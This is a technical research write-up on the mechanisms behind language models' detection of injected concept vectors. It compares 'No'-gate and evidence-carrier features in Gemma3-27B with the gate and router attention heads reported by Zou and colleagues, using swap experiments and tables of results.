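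Post-training seems to develop this default. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported injections in 42.3% of clean runs, about as often as in injected ones, and its top gate responded much less to injection. The default is at least partly separate from refusal. At a lower injection strength, removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%, but the gate kept its usual pattern.

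### The signal that suppresses the gates

The top gate becomes less active whether the researchers add a concept's vector or subtract it. A single upstream feature that rises steadily along one direction can't produce this pattern, but two features can. Let $x$ be the amount of a concept in the stream. One feature responds when $x$ is positive, the other when it is negative, and both inhibit a gate that starts at 10:

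$$g = 10 - 2\max(x, 0) - 2\max(-x, 0) = 10 - 2|x|$$

An injection of 3 or −3 lowers the gate to 4. Without the first feature, the gate stays at 10 for an injection of 3 but still falls to 4 for −3. Each feature therefore matters only for some injections.

The researchers looked for features of this kind, which they called evidence carriers. They selected features that became more active as the injection grew stronger, correlated with detection and naming, and wrote along directions that inhibit the top gates. They found hundreds of thousands, most commonly in layer 38, just after the injection. Some matched the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responded to "Granite". Others were more general, such as features for interjections and informal changes of topic.

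Resetting all the evidence carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activity in the injected runs, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six example concepts, which is direct evidence that the carriers suppress the gate. Resetting the strongest 5% also had a substantial effect, while resetting features with only weak links to the gate changed little.

However, suppressing this one gate doesn't guarantee that Gemma will report the concept. The carriers also lowered the gate's activity for "Monuments", which Gemma never detected. Across concepts, the gate's activity had a correlation of −0.23 with detection, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The researchers suggest that detection fails when the suppression is too weak, but other gates and routes must also affect detection.

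Gemma may detect some concepts more easily because their vectors happen to point towards "yes", but this simpler explanation can't account for every detection. To test it, the researchers subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the difference in both directions. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two opposite injections should work. Both worked for 23.3% of the pairs made from concepts that Gemma detected fairly often, compared with 3.2% of the pairs made from concepts it detected less often.

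Direct logit attribution finds the gates easily because they write "No" almost directly to the output. It misses the carriers because each one contributes very little and their combined effect comes from making the gates less active. Adding up the carriers' direct contributions wouldn't capture this indirect effect.

### A trigger with hundreds of thousands of parts

There is mixed evidence that the carriers together trigger the signal, which here is the suppression of the gates. The researchers reset 441,000 carriers, about 7% of all the transcoder features after the injection. The table compares the results with those for the gates. It uses the earlier formulas for necessity and sufficiency and a detection rate of zero in clean runs.

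| | Gates | Evidence carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed | Up to 200 | Up to 441,000 |
| Detection in injected runs | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| After reset to clean activity | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Clean runs given injected activity | At most 25.1% | About 10.5% |
| Necessity | 74% | 64% |
| Sufficiency | At most 64% | About 27% |

By Frank's rule, the carriers look more like amplifiers than the gates do because their sufficiency is low, even though they act earlier and suppress the gates. Their sufficiency may be low because adding carrier activity to a clean run does not add the injected vector itself, which later layers can read directly. The researchers also changed features only at the last token of the prompt, so any signal at earlier tokens was missing too.

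The carriers probably don't all have the same role. Those in layer 38 come so soon after the injection that they likely respond to the vector itself. A carrier in layer 44 might respond to earlier carriers, which would make it an amplifier. Resetting all the carriers at once can't distinguish these two roles.

Which features make up the trigger also seems to depend on the concept. If geological features matter for "Granite" and astronomical ones for "Constellations", the set that starts the signal for one concept may be much smaller than 441,000. "Trigger" is then a reasonable name for the group of early carriers that respond to a particular injection, but it would be misleading for a single carrier and too broad for the full list.

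Averaged over 100 concepts, detection fell gradually as the researchers reset more carriers. This does not rule out a shared threshold, which could make the signal collapse suddenly once enough carriers were reset. If the collapse came at a different point for each concept, the average would still fall gradually.

In a comment on an online summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Frank compared the "No" gates with the refusal gate and noted that they work in opposite ways. They also act at different stages. The refusal gate's closest counterpart here is the population of carriers, while the "No" gates are more like the late components that write a refusal.

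### Heads that report an injection and its position

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger role for attention heads. The prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words or at none of them, and the model must answer with that word's label or "none". They count whichever of these eleven answers scores highest at the first output token as the model's answer, so the model can't use its own reply as evidence, and no judge is needed.

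The experiments tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, with injections in the first few layers. The models named the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of injected runs, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. In runs without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time.

The models rarely located random vectors of the same size (0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of the time), which Zou and colleagues take as evidence against a general detector of unusual activity. But the comparison is uneven, because they selected the 300 concepts from a large vocabulary that each model located best and did not filter the random vectors. Qwen located a sample of low-ranked concepts only 1.7% of the time. The result shows that a vector's size alone isn't enough for the models to locate it, but not that they detect concepts in general.

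To find heads that affect whether a model reports any position, Zou and colleagues searched the middle layers for groups of 32 that worked well together. They searched once for heads whose clean activity suppressed reports in injected runs, and again for heads whose injected activity produced reports in clean runs. They called both groups gate heads. The table shows how often each model named a position, right or wrong.

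| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected run | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Injected run, clean gate heads | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |
| Clean run | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Clean run, injected gate heads | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

The first swap removes 85% to 94% of the gap between injected and clean runs, and the second produces 60% to 86% of it. The two searches chose different heads, with only about half in common, so these results don't show that a single group is both necessary and sufficient. The groups are also fairly broad, since 32 heads are a quarter of all the heads in the layers searched in Llama and Gemma, although they had larger effects than random groups of the same size.

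It isn't clear whether these gate heads also work by releasing a default answer. A swap removes a head's clean output and inserts its injected output at the same time. The clean output might promote "none", the injected output might promote a position, or both might be true. Zeroing the heads in clean runs would help distinguish these possibilities.

Zou and colleagues then swapped heads one at a time and measured how often the model still named the right position. Most heads made little difference, but one or two in a later layer of each model had a large effect. The researchers called these router heads. When they forced the router heads to attend to a different candidate, the models named that candidate in 63%, 70% and 36% of runs. Gemma was the least consistent and still named the original position in 28% of runs.

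Router heads resemble the decision heads that Sun and colleagues found in their study of persuasion, because in both cases where the head attends helps determine the answer. Router heads don't start the signal. An injection makes them attend more to the token just after the injected word than to the word itself, so an earlier component has probably copied information there. That component would be a better candidate for the trigger, but the search for gate heads started many layers after the injection and could have missed it.

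The gate heads' response depends more on the direction of a change than on its size, so one concept can change the stream almost as much as another and still produce a much weaker response. An injection alters the keys that a gate head reads. The effect on the head's attention scores is the size of that alteration multiplied by the component of the head's query in the same direction. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with concepts that they located poorly. For the well-located concepts, the main alteration was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, but the query's component along it was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large.

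### Swapping in two injections at once

Swapping one set of heads at a time doesn't fully separate whether a model reports an injection from where it locates the injection. Suppose an analyst copies the gate heads' activity from a run with an injection at position 3 into a clean run, and the model becomes more likely to report a position. The gate heads may have carried only the information that something changed, or also where it changed. Swapping the router heads is ambiguous too, because accuracy falls whether the model names the wrong position or answers "none".

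Zou and colleagues used a crossed swap to give the two groups of heads conflicting positions. Starting from a clean run, they replaced the gate heads' activity with that from an injection at one position, and the router heads' activity with that from an injection at another. The model should name the first position if the gate heads determine which position it names, and the second if the router heads do. Wang and colleagues had used similar conflicts to separate the name and position signals in GPT-2 small.

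| Model's answer | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate heads' position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Router heads' position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Each other position, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

The answers mostly followed the router heads. Llama named the gate heads' position even less often than an average position that neither group supplied. However, the router heads' control is far from complete. In runs where the model named a position, it chose the router heads' position about 76% of the time in Qwen, 66% in Gemma and 51% in Llama.

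The crossed swap shows that the gate heads have little influence on the position once the router heads' output is fixed. The gate heads might still influence it in normal use, because they come earlier and might help direct the router heads' attention. Replacing the router heads' output hides any such effect.

Zou and colleagues also varied the two groups separately to test whether the model reported a position at all. These are the rates at which it did so in clean runs.

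| Heads given injected activity | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Router heads only | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Gate heads only | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| Both groups | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

If the gate heads control whether the router heads' information reaches the answer, the router heads should have a larger effect when the gate heads also have injected activity. In Gemma, the router heads lowered the rate by 2.4 percentage points without injected activity in the gate heads and raised it by 19.0 points with it. In Qwen, they raised the rate by 3.5 points without it and 14.1 with it. In Llama, the increases were 5.5 and 6.0 points, so the two groups' effects roughly added up. Llama's rate with both groups was close to that of an ordinary injected run, which may have left little room for a larger effect. Still, the evidence that the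 gate heads control the router heads' effect comes mainly from Qwen and Gemma.

### Attention heads or feed-forward features

The two studies appear to disagree about attention. In Gemma3-27B, replacing the entire output of any one attention layer had little effect on detection. None of the 50 heads with the highest attribution scores made it easier for a probe to tell detected concepts from undetected ones. The researchers concluded that no single head or layer was critical.

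This evidence doesn't rule out a group of gate heads like the one Zou and colleagues found. Those heads are spread over four to eight layers, and the search chose them for their joint effect, so removing one layer at a time could leave enough of them working to hide their importance. The probe test is even weaker evidence about causes. If the stream already contains the information the probe uses, adding a head's output won't improve the probe, whatever effect that head has later. The researchers' own attribution analysis found contributions from attention in layers 39 and 61, and they call attention's role unclear.

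Zou and colleagues did not test feed-forward blocks. The gate heads they found could act through later feed-forward features that promote "none", or respond to earlier features like the evidence carriers. Finding a circuit of heads is therefore not evidence against the feature-based account.

The tasks also place different demands on attention. In the ten-position task, the injection occurs at an earlier word and the answer comes at the end, so attention heads have to move the information from one to the other. In Gemma3-27B, concept-related features respond at the last token of the prompt, where feed-forward blocks can process the signal without moving it. The earlier injection in the ten-position task also leaves many more layers that can respond, and the answer has to give a location.

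Other studies support this explanation. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts only into earlier text and found that a 32-billion-parameter model could still detect them, which requires attention to information stored at those positions. The default answer of "no" was strong there too. With a simple question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, although better prompts helped greatly.

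In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report internal values, such as a neuron's activity at a particular word. Attention heads in these models moved the value to where the model produced its answer. Some heads attended to the relevant word mainly when the researchers had altered the value. Training may have created these heads, so they don't show what an ordinary model does. The heads that carried altered values only partly overlapped with those that carried natural ones, so a model may detect injections with a different circuit from the one it uses to report natural activity.

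Differences in the models, the search methods and the form of the answer could also contribute to the disagreement. To compare the results more directly, researchers could search for groups of heads in Gemma3-27B on the original detection task, and reset feed-forward features in the three smaller models on the ten-position task.
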